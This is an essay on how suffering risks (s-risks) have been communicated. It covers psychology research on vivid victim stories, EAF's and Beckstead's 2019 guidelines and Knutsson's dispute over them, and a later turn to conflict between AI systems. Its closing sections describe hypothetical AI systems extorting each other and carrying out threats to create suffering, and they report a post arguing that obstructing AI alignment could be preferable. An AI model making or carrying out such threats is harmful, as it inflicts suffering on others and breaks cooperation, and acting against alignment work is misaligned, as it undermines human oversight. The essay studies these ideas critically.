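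People may also hold back from hurting a machine they don't believe can suffer. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI. Although they did not perceive it as sentient, they harmed it in only about 1.8 of 3 rounds on average, which is still more than half. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. An audience could recoil from Matt for the same reason, so its discomfort would not show that the story had convinced anyone that software can suffer.

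*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports a nationally representative survey of 3,500 people, conducted in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The median respondent expected sentient AI within five years, according to *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*. The Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, found that moral concern for AI rose between the two years, as did the sense of threat and support for banning technologies related to sentience. During that time, a Google engineer publicly raised the possibility that AI systems were sentient, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey can't show which events changed people's minds, but the figures suggest that an audience today would find Greta's situation less outlandish than one in 2017 did.

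### One child or three million

Psychologists have long suspected that people do more for one identified victim than for many anonymous ones. This identifiable victim effect is the best-known reason to expect Greta's story to work better than an abstract list of scenarios.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared how statistics and one child's story affect donations. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. One group read facts about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. The other saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read a few lines about her. Half of each group had first read a short explanation that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.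 A later experiment, with 159 people, included a group who read Rokia's story and the statistics together.

| What donors read | Average gift, first experiment | Average gift, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Statistics, after the lesson | $1.26 | Not tested |
| Rokia's story, after the lesson | $1.36 | Not tested |
| Rokia's story with the statistics | Not tested | $1.43 |

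The lesson made donors less generous to Rokia without making them noticeably more generous to the millions. Adding the statistics to her story had much the same result. Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy for an individual fades when people start to calculate. In another of their experiments, people who had just answered arithmetic questions gave less to Rokia than people who had just answered questions about their feelings.

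Daniel's talk resembles the combined appeal, with one named victim followed by large numbers and a long argument. If the finding holds, the argument would have removed much of the sympathy people felt for Greta. Small and colleagues also guessed that deliberate thought might increase generosity towards people who arouse little sympathy at first, such as needy foreigners. In that case, careful argument might help Tomasik's suffering subroutines more than a story would, since hardly anyone pities them at first.

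But the finding may not hold. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated and extended the work, and the *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists it as a failed replication. The estimated effect was zero, and the upper end of the margin of error would have explained only 0.3% of the variation.

Results in the wider literature are similar. Across 41 comparisons of identified and unidentified victims, the average correlation between identifying a victim and receiving help was 0.05, which is tiny. Identifying a single victim appeared to increase help slightly, while identifying a group appeared to reduce it. The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Correcting for this bias lowers the correlation to about 0.002.

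A story can move people without changing what they do. In several experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made participants feel more but did not make them more willing to donate, even when the researchers added a mental imagery exercise. In one of the experiments, some participants read a description of a hospital's work and others read a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer. Those who read the letter felt more emotion but were willing to give less. People who felt terrible for Greta may also have done nothing to support FRI.

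*Black Mirror* may also suit some audiences better than others. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two experiments that found no difference between appeals built around one victim and appeals built around many. One possible explanation in the paper is that the averages hide opposite reactions: people who think less analytically may respond to a single victim, while donors who want the greatest impact may respond to statistics. Daniel was speaking to effective altruists, who would mostly fall into the second group, but nobody has tested this explanation on them.

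His move from one Greta to a large population raises another difficulty. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier results) covering 13,259 people, examined "compassion fade", the tendency to offer more help to one sufferer than to a large group with the same needs. It found that larger groups of victims were associated with weaker responses. Although a billion Gretas are a billion times worse than one, an audience probably won't feel anything close to that difference.

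A victim's suffering can even lower people's opinion of her. According to just-world theory, people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve, so innocent suffering unsettles them, and some relieve the discomfort by thinking less of the victim. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* pooled 55 results from 50 years of research and found a small effect of this kind, which was larger when the material was more upsetting. The older studies also tended to use more upsetting material, so it's hard to tell whether the material or the age of the study made the difference. If the victim is digital, listeners can relieve their discomfort especially easily by deciding that she was only a program.

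All of these findings concern people who were asked to help real or realistic human beings. Rokia's story came with an envelope for donations, but nobody can send Greta money. A donation to FRI would at best prevent somebody else's suffering in the distant future. Greta also differs from the people in these studies because she is a digital copy. When Americans read about sick children who needed an expensive drug, they offered less to named Russian children than to named American ones. The experiments don't show how foreign an upload would seem. Greta might seem more foreign than either group of children, or much less so because she speaks English, likes her toast a certain way and has a human face on screen.

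### Does a story make the future look more likely?

An honest speaker might want listeners to sympathize with Greta, but not to overestimate how likely her fate is. Several classic experiments suggest that a vivid story may have both effects.

Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. In results he published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to expect one, and likewise for Ford, although imagining the outcome gave them no information about the voters. The usual explanation is the mental shortcut Daniel described, in which people judge an outcome more likely when it comes easily to mind. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a post on the EA Forum, lists the same shortcut among the reasons people overestimate the risk of memorable events.

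In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. Apparently they took the difficulty of picturing the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

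Greta is easy to picture, so on this evidence her story would raise an audience's estimate of how likely such a scenario is. The subroutines and worker programs that most s-risk writers consider more plausible are very hard to picture, so asking an audience to imagine them may make them seem less likely. This is a guess based on a study of an imaginary illness. Since the donation experiments failed to replicate, these two old experiments also need to be repeated with more participants.

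Added detail can also make a story seem more probable. In the most famous experiment from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. About 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

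Another of their experiments is closer to Daniel's talk. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, although the second scenario could not be more likely than the first. The forecasters found the suspension easier to believe when the invasion gave a reason for it.

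Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Daniel's listeners also had no plainer scenario to compare with Greta's story, which gives a reason for her suffering (a customer who wants perfect toast). Daniel did tell them that her story wouldn't happen, whereas the forecasters' question gave no such warning about Poland. These experiments can't show whether such a warning removes the extra credibility.

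Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but how many people make the mistake depends on how the question is asked. Fewer do when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. Gary Charness and colleagues found in 2010 that paying for correct answers and letting people discuss the problem in small groups also reduced the mistake considerably. Forum readers who argue about probabilities in public have something like those group discussions, while people who watch a talk in silence have neither discussion nor payment.

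A story may be worth some distortion if it helps people understand. According to the post on risk communication, dramatised videos produce better understanding and engagement than lecture-like ones. This is a reason to open with *Black Mirror*, as long as people come to understand the right thing.

### Fear with nothing to do

Health campaigners have studied frightening messages for decades and still disagree about them. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute in which the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them and the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Critics argue that fear makes people defensive.

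The largest body of evidence supports the campaigners. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 127 articles with about 27,000 participants, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, but they did not backfire without this advice.

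*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a popular theory that people who feel threatened ask whether a remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. They deal with the danger if they believe both, and otherwise deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. The post on risk communication similarly warns that emotional appeals without matching steps to take can lead to panic and apathy. Tannenbaum's results support only the milder claim that people respond less when nobody tells them what to do.

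When frightening messages work, they may mainly change people's opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

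A vaccine is a very easy remedy. Many of Daniel's listeners could have donated to FRI, but they had little reason to feel sure that a donation would prevent anything. By this theory, some of them should have looked for a reason to dismiss the subject, and the strangeness of s-risks would have given them one. The record of the talk doesn't show whether any did.

The main weakness of the comparison with health campaigns is that the audience is not the one in danger. A person who sees a poster about tetanus fears for her own body, whereas Greta is someone else, a fictional character made of software. Daniel's audience may have felt pity or disgust rather than fear, and a study of vaccination is a poor guide to either. The comparison works best for the people on LessWrong who worried about waking from cryonic storage in a personal hell. They could picture themselves as the victim, and they could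 be certain of avoiding that fate by not signing up.

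## Why did s-risk organisations advise against graphic descriptions, and who objected?

The experiments on vivid stories measure what an average reader does. In 2019 the organisation behind Daniel's talk was more worried about unusual readers, who might conclude that the future would contain so much suffering that humanity ought to die out, and then try to bring that about. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) gave writers four recommendations for making this less likely, one of which was to use graphic descriptions of suffering sparingly.

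Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges ran EAF. Their co-authors, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, had suggested in 2016 that people neglect s-risks partly because the victims arouse little empathy, so at least two of the four knew that a vivid story might help the cause. The four wrote the first version in March 2019, shared it privately, and last revised it on 10 September.

### What EAF asked of writers

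Vollmer and colleagues wrote for effective altruists mainly concerned with suffering in the long-term future. They wanted these readers to follow the advice in all public communication, including journal articles, talks and social media posts.

Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to consider whether anyone, including people who heard a garbled version at third hand, could conclude that it might be good to cause human extinction or to obstruct efforts to prevent it. They thought a text was especially risky if it presented raising the risk of extinction as praiseworthy, drew attention to the option of destroying the world or suggested how to do it. They advised writers to reconsider publishing a text if such ideas were its core, though researchers could still share it privately, as EAF had done with some success. In general, they preferred articles about practical ways to reduce s-risks that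 don't mention how bad the future could be overall.

Vollmer and colleagues asked writers who wanted to discuss such questions anyway to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the other side. Writers should include some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. They suggested texts to cite, and claimed that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. The best case for work on s-risks would then depend on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do it. This is compatible with Tomasik's 70% estimate, which covers suffering but not happiness. If honesty and cooperation conflicted, Vollmer and colleagues wanted writers to choose honesty.

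They also encouraged writers to promote compromise between value systems and to acknowledge that preventing extinction and building a flourishing future are other good ways to shape the long term.

Vollmer and colleagues feared that graphic descriptions of actual or possible suffering could lead to "rash emotional decisions" with harmful consequences, and could distort readers' view of how likely particular outcomes are. They accepted that such descriptions may be important for showing how bad an experience can be, but asked writers to use them only where they are integral to the main point, and to consider adding context and caveats. They gave the same advice about vivid descriptions of dystopian futures, which would include most episodes of *Black Mirror*.

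Vollmer and colleagues offer no evidence for either effect. Older experiments in which people imagined elections and illnesses give some support to the worry about likelihood. The worry about rash decisions has less support, since people in the donation experiments often felt more without doing more. But those experiments report averages, which reveal little about how one unusually determined reader in ten thousand would act.

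Daniel's talk would have needed few changes to comply. His notes tell Greta's story briefly, without dwelling on her pain, and concede that it won't happen. It is less clear that she was integral, because his case for taking the probability of s-risks seriously doesn't depend on her. EAF evidently wasn't embarrassed by the talk, since it was still recommending it to other organisations in 2019 as one of four introductory readings. EAF was mainly concerned with pessimism rather than imagery, and the checklist at the end of the guidelines doesn't mention graphic descriptions.

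### Three beliefs

Vollmer and colleagues were afraid of a particular combination of beliefs, which they called NNT:

- **Negative future:** on its present course, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** a person should always maximise expected value from her own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules and the values of most other people.
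- **Taking ideas seriously:** it is good to act on one's explicit beliefs literally and to look for unconventional ways of doing so.

A pessimist who respects other people's rights may do no more than write about their views, and a unilateralist who expects a wonderful future has no obvious reason to prevent it. But someone with all three beliefs could come to see human extinction as something to bring about. Vollmer and colleagues claim that the combination makes harm much more likely, though not inevitable.

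The organisations already discouraged naive unilateralism, but expected some people to adopt it anyway. They didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously in general, because it is central to effective altruism. The remaining factor they could address was pessimism, which their own writing might be spreading.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people read a body of writing on s-risks, and that 20% of them become pessimists, 2% are naive unilateralists and 25% take ideas literally. If these traits are independent, ten readers have all three. Halving the number of pessimists would leave five such readers, but so would halving the number of unilateralists, and then nobody would have to keep quiet about the future. The case for targeting pessimism depends on how much further anyone could reduce unilateralism, and on how much is lost when people who sincerely expect a bad future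 stop saying so.

Other suffering-focused writers have concentrated on unilateralism. The forum post *Varieties of minimalist moral views* discusses views on which one outcome is better than another only because it contains less of what is bad, and argues that people who hold them still have reason to respect rights, cooperate and oppose "absurd acts". Vinding's book *Suffering Focused Ethics* (2020) has a chapter called "Creating Happiness at the Price of Suffering Is Wrong" and a later one called "We Should Be Cooperative". He evidently thought a writer could defend the ethics in full and also discourage violence.

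### A despised group

Vollmer and colleagues argued that violence in the name of reducing suffering would be wrong and would also harm their own cause. They thought an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly add to total suffering. AI alignment researchers would stop trusting them and exclude them from the most valuable work, and donors and talented recruits would go elsewhere. If reducers of suffering became "a despised group", they wrote, any future work would be impossible.

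The phrase is Tomasik's, and the guidelines link to the part of his essay on future suffering where he uses it. He gave several examples of how a few people can discredit a whole movement. Opponents of technology are compared to the Unabomber, and a few activists' violent tactics have damaged the reputation of people who want to protect animals. Almost everyone already cares about preventing suffering, and he didn't want "suffering reducers" to become a name that people hated automatically.

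Tomasik had another reason to cooperate besides reputation. He thought some people would keep developing AI and settling space whatever critics did, and would end up with most of the world's power. In his view, suffering reducers had a tiny chance of complete victory if they fought these people, but a much better chance of getting part of what they wanted, such as fewer suffering simulations, if they compromised. He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the best strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with persuading him of this argument, after some initial resistance.

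In the same essay, however, Tomasik says that colonising space would probably increase suffering. He offered to cooperate with people he disagreed with while stating the disagreement openly, whereas EAF asked writers to cooperate partly by stating such disagreements less often.

Tomasik last revised the essay on 2 July 2019, a few months after EAF first drafted its guidelines, but there is no evidence that the guidelines led him to cut the mentions of torture chambers and death camps in his 2011 version.

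### What the other side promised

Nick Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) is a companion document for organisations that care mainly about extinction and humanity's potential. Beckstead was then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects. He had argued in his doctoral thesis that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, largely because of the good it could contain.

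Its endorsers included much of effective altruism's leadership: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, as well as Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. The two documents refer to each other and contain roughly matching requests.

| | EAF's requests to suffering-focused writers | Beckstead's requests to longtermist writers |
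|---|---|---|
| How the future will go | Avoid spreading the view that it will be bad overall | Acknowledge that it could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Moral disagreement | Include some of the best arguments against your own ethics | Point out contested assumptions, such as the high value of many happy future generations |
| Practical work | Write about ways to reduce s-risks, and acknowledge work against extinction | Mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, if you are comfortable doing so and the audience is receptive |
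| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Beckstead gave examples of what could go wrong without extinction, including failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, and a single world power run on bad principles. He suggested that anyone writing a foundational text on longtermism should consider asking Vollmer or Gloor for comments. He also said that following the truth meant not citing work that didn't deserve it and not treating an idea as more plausible than one believed it to be.

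He made no separate recommendation about graphic descriptions, but he asked longtermists to follow EAF's guidelines, which included the advice on imagery, whenever they discussed ways of reducing astronomical harms. Bostrom, one of his endorsers, had written the treadmill passage in *Superintelligence*, which is more graphic than anything in Daniel's notes.

Both documents also rule out violence, in nearly identical words. They state that people who advocate or commit severe and straightforward violations of common-sense ethics are unwelcome, and ask readers to report them. In Beckstead's examples, robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause is a clear violation, while stealing a laptop for the same cause is wrong but not covered, because it isn't violent. An animal activist who breaks into a factory farm and injures a guard in self-defence is a borderline case. None of the examples involves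 trying to cause extinction, the danger EAF had in mind.

### Knutsson's case

Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who wrote the introduction to suffering-focused ethics with Vinding, objected to both documents. In October 2019, while a PhD student in philosophy at Stockholm University, he published a long essay accusing effective altruists of working behind the scenes to influence what scholars write about the value of the future (Knutsson 2019).

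Some of his account is well documented because he quotes dated messages. On 18 July 2019, Torges sent him both sets of guidelines, neither of which was public. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and said that EAF would promote future pessimism and s-risks "to a lesser extent". In return, EAF had been able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Torges was confident that everyone would gain.

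On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. The paper concerns the objection that negative utilitarianism implies that people should kill everyone if they can. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Torges also asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson felt uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, and mentioned that the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford had similar reservations. Three days later Knutsson asked FRI to remove him from its website.

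That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF one million dollars over two years. Beckstead was one of the two people who had investigated the grant. Spread evenly, it came to 500,000 dollars a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of 994,000 dollars.

Knutsson is the only source for other claims. He says EAF essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines, which he understood to be binding on people EAF employed or funded. According to Knutsson, Vollmer said he might have discouraged somebody from posting about the world destruction paper on the EA Forum if the post had used that framing. Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was due to give a seminar arguing that extinction could be good overall, but Knutsson doesn't know what Torges told him. Knutsson thinks it would have been fine to ask the professor to write in a way that wouldn't encourage killers,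 but wrong to ask him to change his conclusions.

Knutsson asks whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views, and speculates that Beckstead may have seen it as a chance to suppress ethical views that rival his own. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have been made without the guidelines. He says he doesn't have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay and doesn't attribute bad intentions to anyone at EAF.

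In November Knutsson asked both organisations whether Open Philanthropy had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, or had encouraged EAF not to endorse the view that the future will be bad. He also asked whether Beckstead had edited EAF's document or wanted it to recommend his own thesis, which it did. According to Knutsson's separate record of his exchange with EAF (2019), Torges replied that he couldn't share more information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in discussing the matter with him. Open Philanthropy referred Knutsson to its page about the grant.

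Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* is more informative than Knutsson allowed. It says that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise do harm, and that the funder had therefore felt ambivalent about EAF. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees to put more emphasis on goals that different value systems share. So the funder wanted to change how EAF presented its work, and said so publicly. The page doesn't mention the guidelines or show that EAF had to write them to get the money. But EAF stood to receive half its annual budget, so an explicit condition might not have made much difference.

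Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation, and EAF's guidelines do list other expected benefits, including access to large donors, talented people and senior researchers. He pointed out that several people on the other side of the bargain had promoted consequentialist theories that can also recommend killing. If all that matters is the total amount of happiness, it could be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, accepts a version of this conclusion. Knutsson argues in the world destruction paper that such cases are at least as damaging to other forms of consequentialism as the original objection is to negative utilitarianism. He thinks an optimist convinced that the far future matters overwhelmingly may be dangerous too.

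This is a gap in the NNT argument. An optimist who is also a naive unilateralist and takes ideas literally could do terrible things to protect a future she thinks will be wonderful. Beckstead recognised some of this and asked longtermists to refer to ideas that push against extremism, such as moral uncertainty, but he didn't ask them to say less about how good the future could be. EAF might have defended this difference in treatment on practical grounds. Destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and replacing it with something happier, which would make the pessimist's version of the danger more pressing, though the optimist's version would still be dangerous.

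Knutsson quotes the guidelines at length and criticises the advice on pessimism, citations and publishing, but he doesn't quote or criticise the recommendation on graphic descriptions.

### Replies on the forum

Most of the people who replied to Knutsson in the EA Forum discussion *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* were unimpressed. Peter Hurford, who said he had little allegiance to the people Knutsson accused, thought that guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "seem very reasonable". He objected that Knutsson had hardly checked his claims and hadn't given the accused a chance to respond. Another participant thought that organisations routinely set ethical standards for sharing research. Others said that the essay was too long and that better research would have made it valuable.

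Much of the discussion concerned accusations against individuals that were unrelated to the guidelines, and Knutsson had to correct one of the accusations. An anonymous participant defended him, mainly by arguing that academics should present views they reject as fairly as views they support. EAF was asking its own side to do nearly the same.

Knutsson said he hadn't contacted people first partly because he feared for his safety. He wrote that a philosopher had once posed a threat of lethal violence to him, and that he worried most about someone who thought he stood in the way of a vast and valuable future. In 2018 he had also shown an earlier, substantially different version to some of the people he criticised, including the four who later wrote EAF's guidelines. These are reasons for caution, but they don't add support to his guesses about the grant.

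### EAF goes public

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) published its guidelines in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay. In its review of the year, EAF said that people working on s-risks and people working on extinction had hardly collaborated until 2018. It had responded to feedback from other effective altruists by moving from public moral advocacy towards research, which it considered more pressing anyway. The guidelines continued that change. EAF expected them to reduce the risk of violence and to produce "increased interest in s-risks by major funders", and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

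So EAF itself connected the guidelines with the money, though as an expected benefit of cooperation rather than a condition of the grant. It also admitted that it hadn't asked for feedback systematically enough, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

A commenter under the review thought the bargain was uneven. Longtermists already regard astronomical suffering as terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it, but suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own ethics and soften their criticism of rival views. The commenter suggested that two organisations might work better, one to research s-risks and another to promote suffering-focused ethics.

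EAF replied that both documents ask people to acknowledge moral uncertainty and the other side's arguments while representing their own views honestly. It thought that balanced writing would persuade more effective altruists, and that feedback on the guidelines had been largely positive. The commenter accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but asked whether EAF would discourage people from arguing against work on extinction, or in favour of voluntary human extinction. EAF gave no firm rule, answering briefly that the first seemed fine and that the second "might inspire riskier content", depending on framing and context.

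EAF promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020 and, in the worst case, to drop them. It is unclear what came of that review.

### Did anyone react as EAF feared?

In the guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues tried to guard against wrongful aggression in the name of reducing suffering, though they knew of no specific case when they wrote them.

However, people had already reasoned towards the conclusion that worried the organisations. After reading Daniel's notes in 2017, cousin_it wrote on LessWrong that if hellish outcomes were more likely than good ones, he would prefer a future in which AI killed everyone. He reached this view by comparing scales and probabilities and never mentioned Greta, so cutting her story would probably have made no difference. He wrote openly, among people who argued with him, and gave no hint of wanting to bring extinction about.

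"The case against AI alignment", a LessWrong post of December 2022, went further, arguing that an AI that faithfully served human values could be worse than one that killed everyone, because human values include a readiness to make enemies and outsiders suffer. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to obstruct research meant to prevent AI from destroying humanity, a risk that Vollmer and colleagues had asked writers to consider. The post appeared more than three years after EAF drafted its guidelines, which had no authority over people outside its circle. It is evidence that the pessimistic conclusion can attract someone, but arguing for a conclusion on a forum is very different from acting on it violently.

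Knutsson reports receiving threats of violence. One came from a philosopher, and Knutsson doesn't explain why he was threatened. Another, an email about strangling him slowly, came while he was working for a political party.

The absence of known attacks in 2019 fits two explanations equally well. The danger may always have been tiny, since very few people had read about s-risks and hardly any of them would have had the means to threaten humanity, or the habits of caution that Tomasik and EAF encouraged may have helped. Years without violence can't show whether the guidelines were needed, although a single case would have counted strongly in their favour.

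## How have presentations of s-risks changed since 2017?

Later in 2017, a set of questions and answers about s-risks appeared on its author's website and on the EA Forum. The author was in close contact with FRI and referred newcomers to Daniel's talk, but didn't mention Greta. The main example is an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology or to predict what they would do in a conflict. Bostrom calls this mind crime. Suffering subroutines and wild animals on other planets are mentioned together in one sentence.

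Most of the answers respond to objections, such as the claim that later generations will know more about s-risks and should handle them. Without relying on any particular kind of victim, the author replies that society may by then be locked into a bad course, that later researchers will need earlier work to draw on, and that they may not care enough to act.

Daniel's opening was therefore unlike both earlier presentations and those that came just after it, so measuring the change from Greta exaggerates how much imagery the s-risk writers gave up. Their definitions of an s-risk and the causes they put first changed more.

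### Headaches in utopia

The 2017 answers keep the original definition of an s-risk, which compares the amount of suffering with Earth's total so far. A commenter compared a world where seven billion people suffer horrendous torture with one where an unimaginably large number of people live in bliss, except that each suffers a single pinprick. If only total suffering counts, the second world is worse, which the commenter thought crazy. The commenter was criticizing a moral view, but the definition has the same problem, since enough pinpricks would also exceed Earth's total.

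In December 2019, Jesse Clifton posted the preface to a research agenda for FRI, which would soon be renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk. A reader imagined humans settling many Earth-like planets, as in 1950s science fiction. If each planet had as much suffering as Earth has now, this would be an s-risk, but the reader wasn't sure that such a future was unacceptable. Clifton replied that EAF was reconsidering the definition, and he later added a new one to the preface. It defined s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant compared with the future suffering that people should expect and could influence.

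Suppose Earth's history contains one unit of suffering and people expect the future to contain a million, averaged over all possible outcomes. A scenario that would add a thousand units is an s-risk under the old definition but probably not under the new one, because a thousand units is only a thousandth of the suffering they already expect.

Lukas Gloor explained the change in 2023. He said that calling something an s-risk when it wasn't worth anyone's effort made s-risks in general look unimportant. The old definition also covered a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had an occasional headache, and people took this to mean that such a utopia ought to be prevented, which he and his colleagues never intended. They had received a lot of feedback that this was off-putting, and they made the change while coordinating how they communicated with longtermists who were not suffering-focused.

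DiGiovanni's guide uses the new wording, while Baumann and LessWrong's index page kept the old comparison with Earth.

### Two countries and a simulator

Clifton prioritizes conflict in his preface. He thought that threats against altruistic values by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering, and he cited the Cold War as a precedent. The full agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk dates to January 2020, is about failures of cooperation, including wars, extortion and situations in which all parties would gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to.

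One of its examples is a dispute between two countries over territory they value equally. War would harm them equally, and they agree on each side's chance of winning, perhaps because they both trust a program that simulates the war. Instead of fighting, they could run the program once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Clifton uses symbols, but suppose the territory is worth 100, war does 20 worth of harm to each side, and the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning.

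| | Stronger country | Weaker country |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 40 | 20 |
| One run of the simulator, on average | 60 | 40 |
| After the stronger country wins the simulated war | 100 | 0 |
| Dividing the territory 60 to 40 | 60 | 40 |

Both countries do better with the simulator, because they have the same chances as in a war without the cost. But if the weaker country loses the simulated war, it has nothing, while a real war would still bring it 20 on average. It therefore has a reason to break its promise, and the stronger country has a reason not to trust it. The countries may also disagree about their chances, since each can gain by exaggerating its strength.

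A reader pointed out that the countries could divide the territory so that neither would gain by attacking. Clifton answered that a division may not last if one country is growing stronger. If that country's chance of winning is about to rise to 90%, the weaker one could soon expect to lose 10 by fighting, and would have to accept almost any demand. It may prefer to fight now, while a war is still worth 20. This leaves open how a rising power could make a promise that its neighbour can believe.

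That is a research question about s-risks, although it doesn't involve anyone suffering in a computer. The countries stand in for AI systems, and the war could stand for a threat to create suffering that one of them carries out. Carrying out a threat is wasteful, like war, because the threatener uses resources to cause the harm and may face retaliation. If researchers found out how powerful AIs could make lasting peaceful settlements, fewer threats would be carried out, whoever the victims would have been.

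(The example has an odd connection with the earlier scenarios. Tomasik had worried that an AI would simulate its wars in such detail that the fighters could suffer. Clifton's countries need only the name of the winner, so a crude simulator would do if both sides trusted it, but a more detailed one might be easier to trust.)

The agenda also covers commitment. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. AI systems might similarly rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats. Letting them inspect each other could help, because each would notice the other's preparations. It could also make things worse, because a commitment is of little use unless the other side can see it.

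One proposed safeguard, which the agenda credits to Baumann, is a surrogate goal. An AI that wants to prevent suffering could be made to care just as much about something harmless, such as keeping a certain meaningless file from being deleted. A blackmailer could then threaten to delete the file instead of causing suffering, and if negotiations failed, only the file would be lost. The AI would have to give up as much to save the file as it would to prevent suffering, or the blackmailer would have no reason to switch to the file.

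A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that an AI with no interest in people would find their suffering useful, and thought that conflict and threats were the most plausible routes to an s-risk. Another reader objected that an intergalactic civilisation would meet the old definition if it used 0.01% of its resources on nature simulations or very realistic video games. The reviewer agreed, and said the remark was about the largest s-risks, in which somebody is optimising for suffering. Christiano had said something similar about Daniel's notes. Conflict was therefore the part of the s-risk case that sceptical AI researchers found easiest to accept, and it had become the main subject.

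### From the victim to the culprit

Daniel had called evil intent only a tiny part of the problem. By 2021, *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, placed several agential s-risks among the largest in expectation. Some of the difference comes from classification, since a threat carried out in a conflict is deliberate and so counts as agential, whereas Daniel had listed conflict separately from evil intent. But researchers had also begun to study cruelty for its own sake.

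DiGiovanni's guide draws on Althaus and Baumann's 2020 work on malevolent leaders. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. So people who enjoy causing suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen on power. DiGiovanni worries about what such a person could do with stable rule and advanced technology. He also worries about rulers who aren't sadists but think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, since many ordinary people think so too.

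He opens by defining s-risks, then compares future technology with the Industrial Revolution, which sped up economic growth and led to the suffering of billions of animals in factory farms. He mentions digital minds in general terms, as workers or research subjects, without a scene like Greta's cell.

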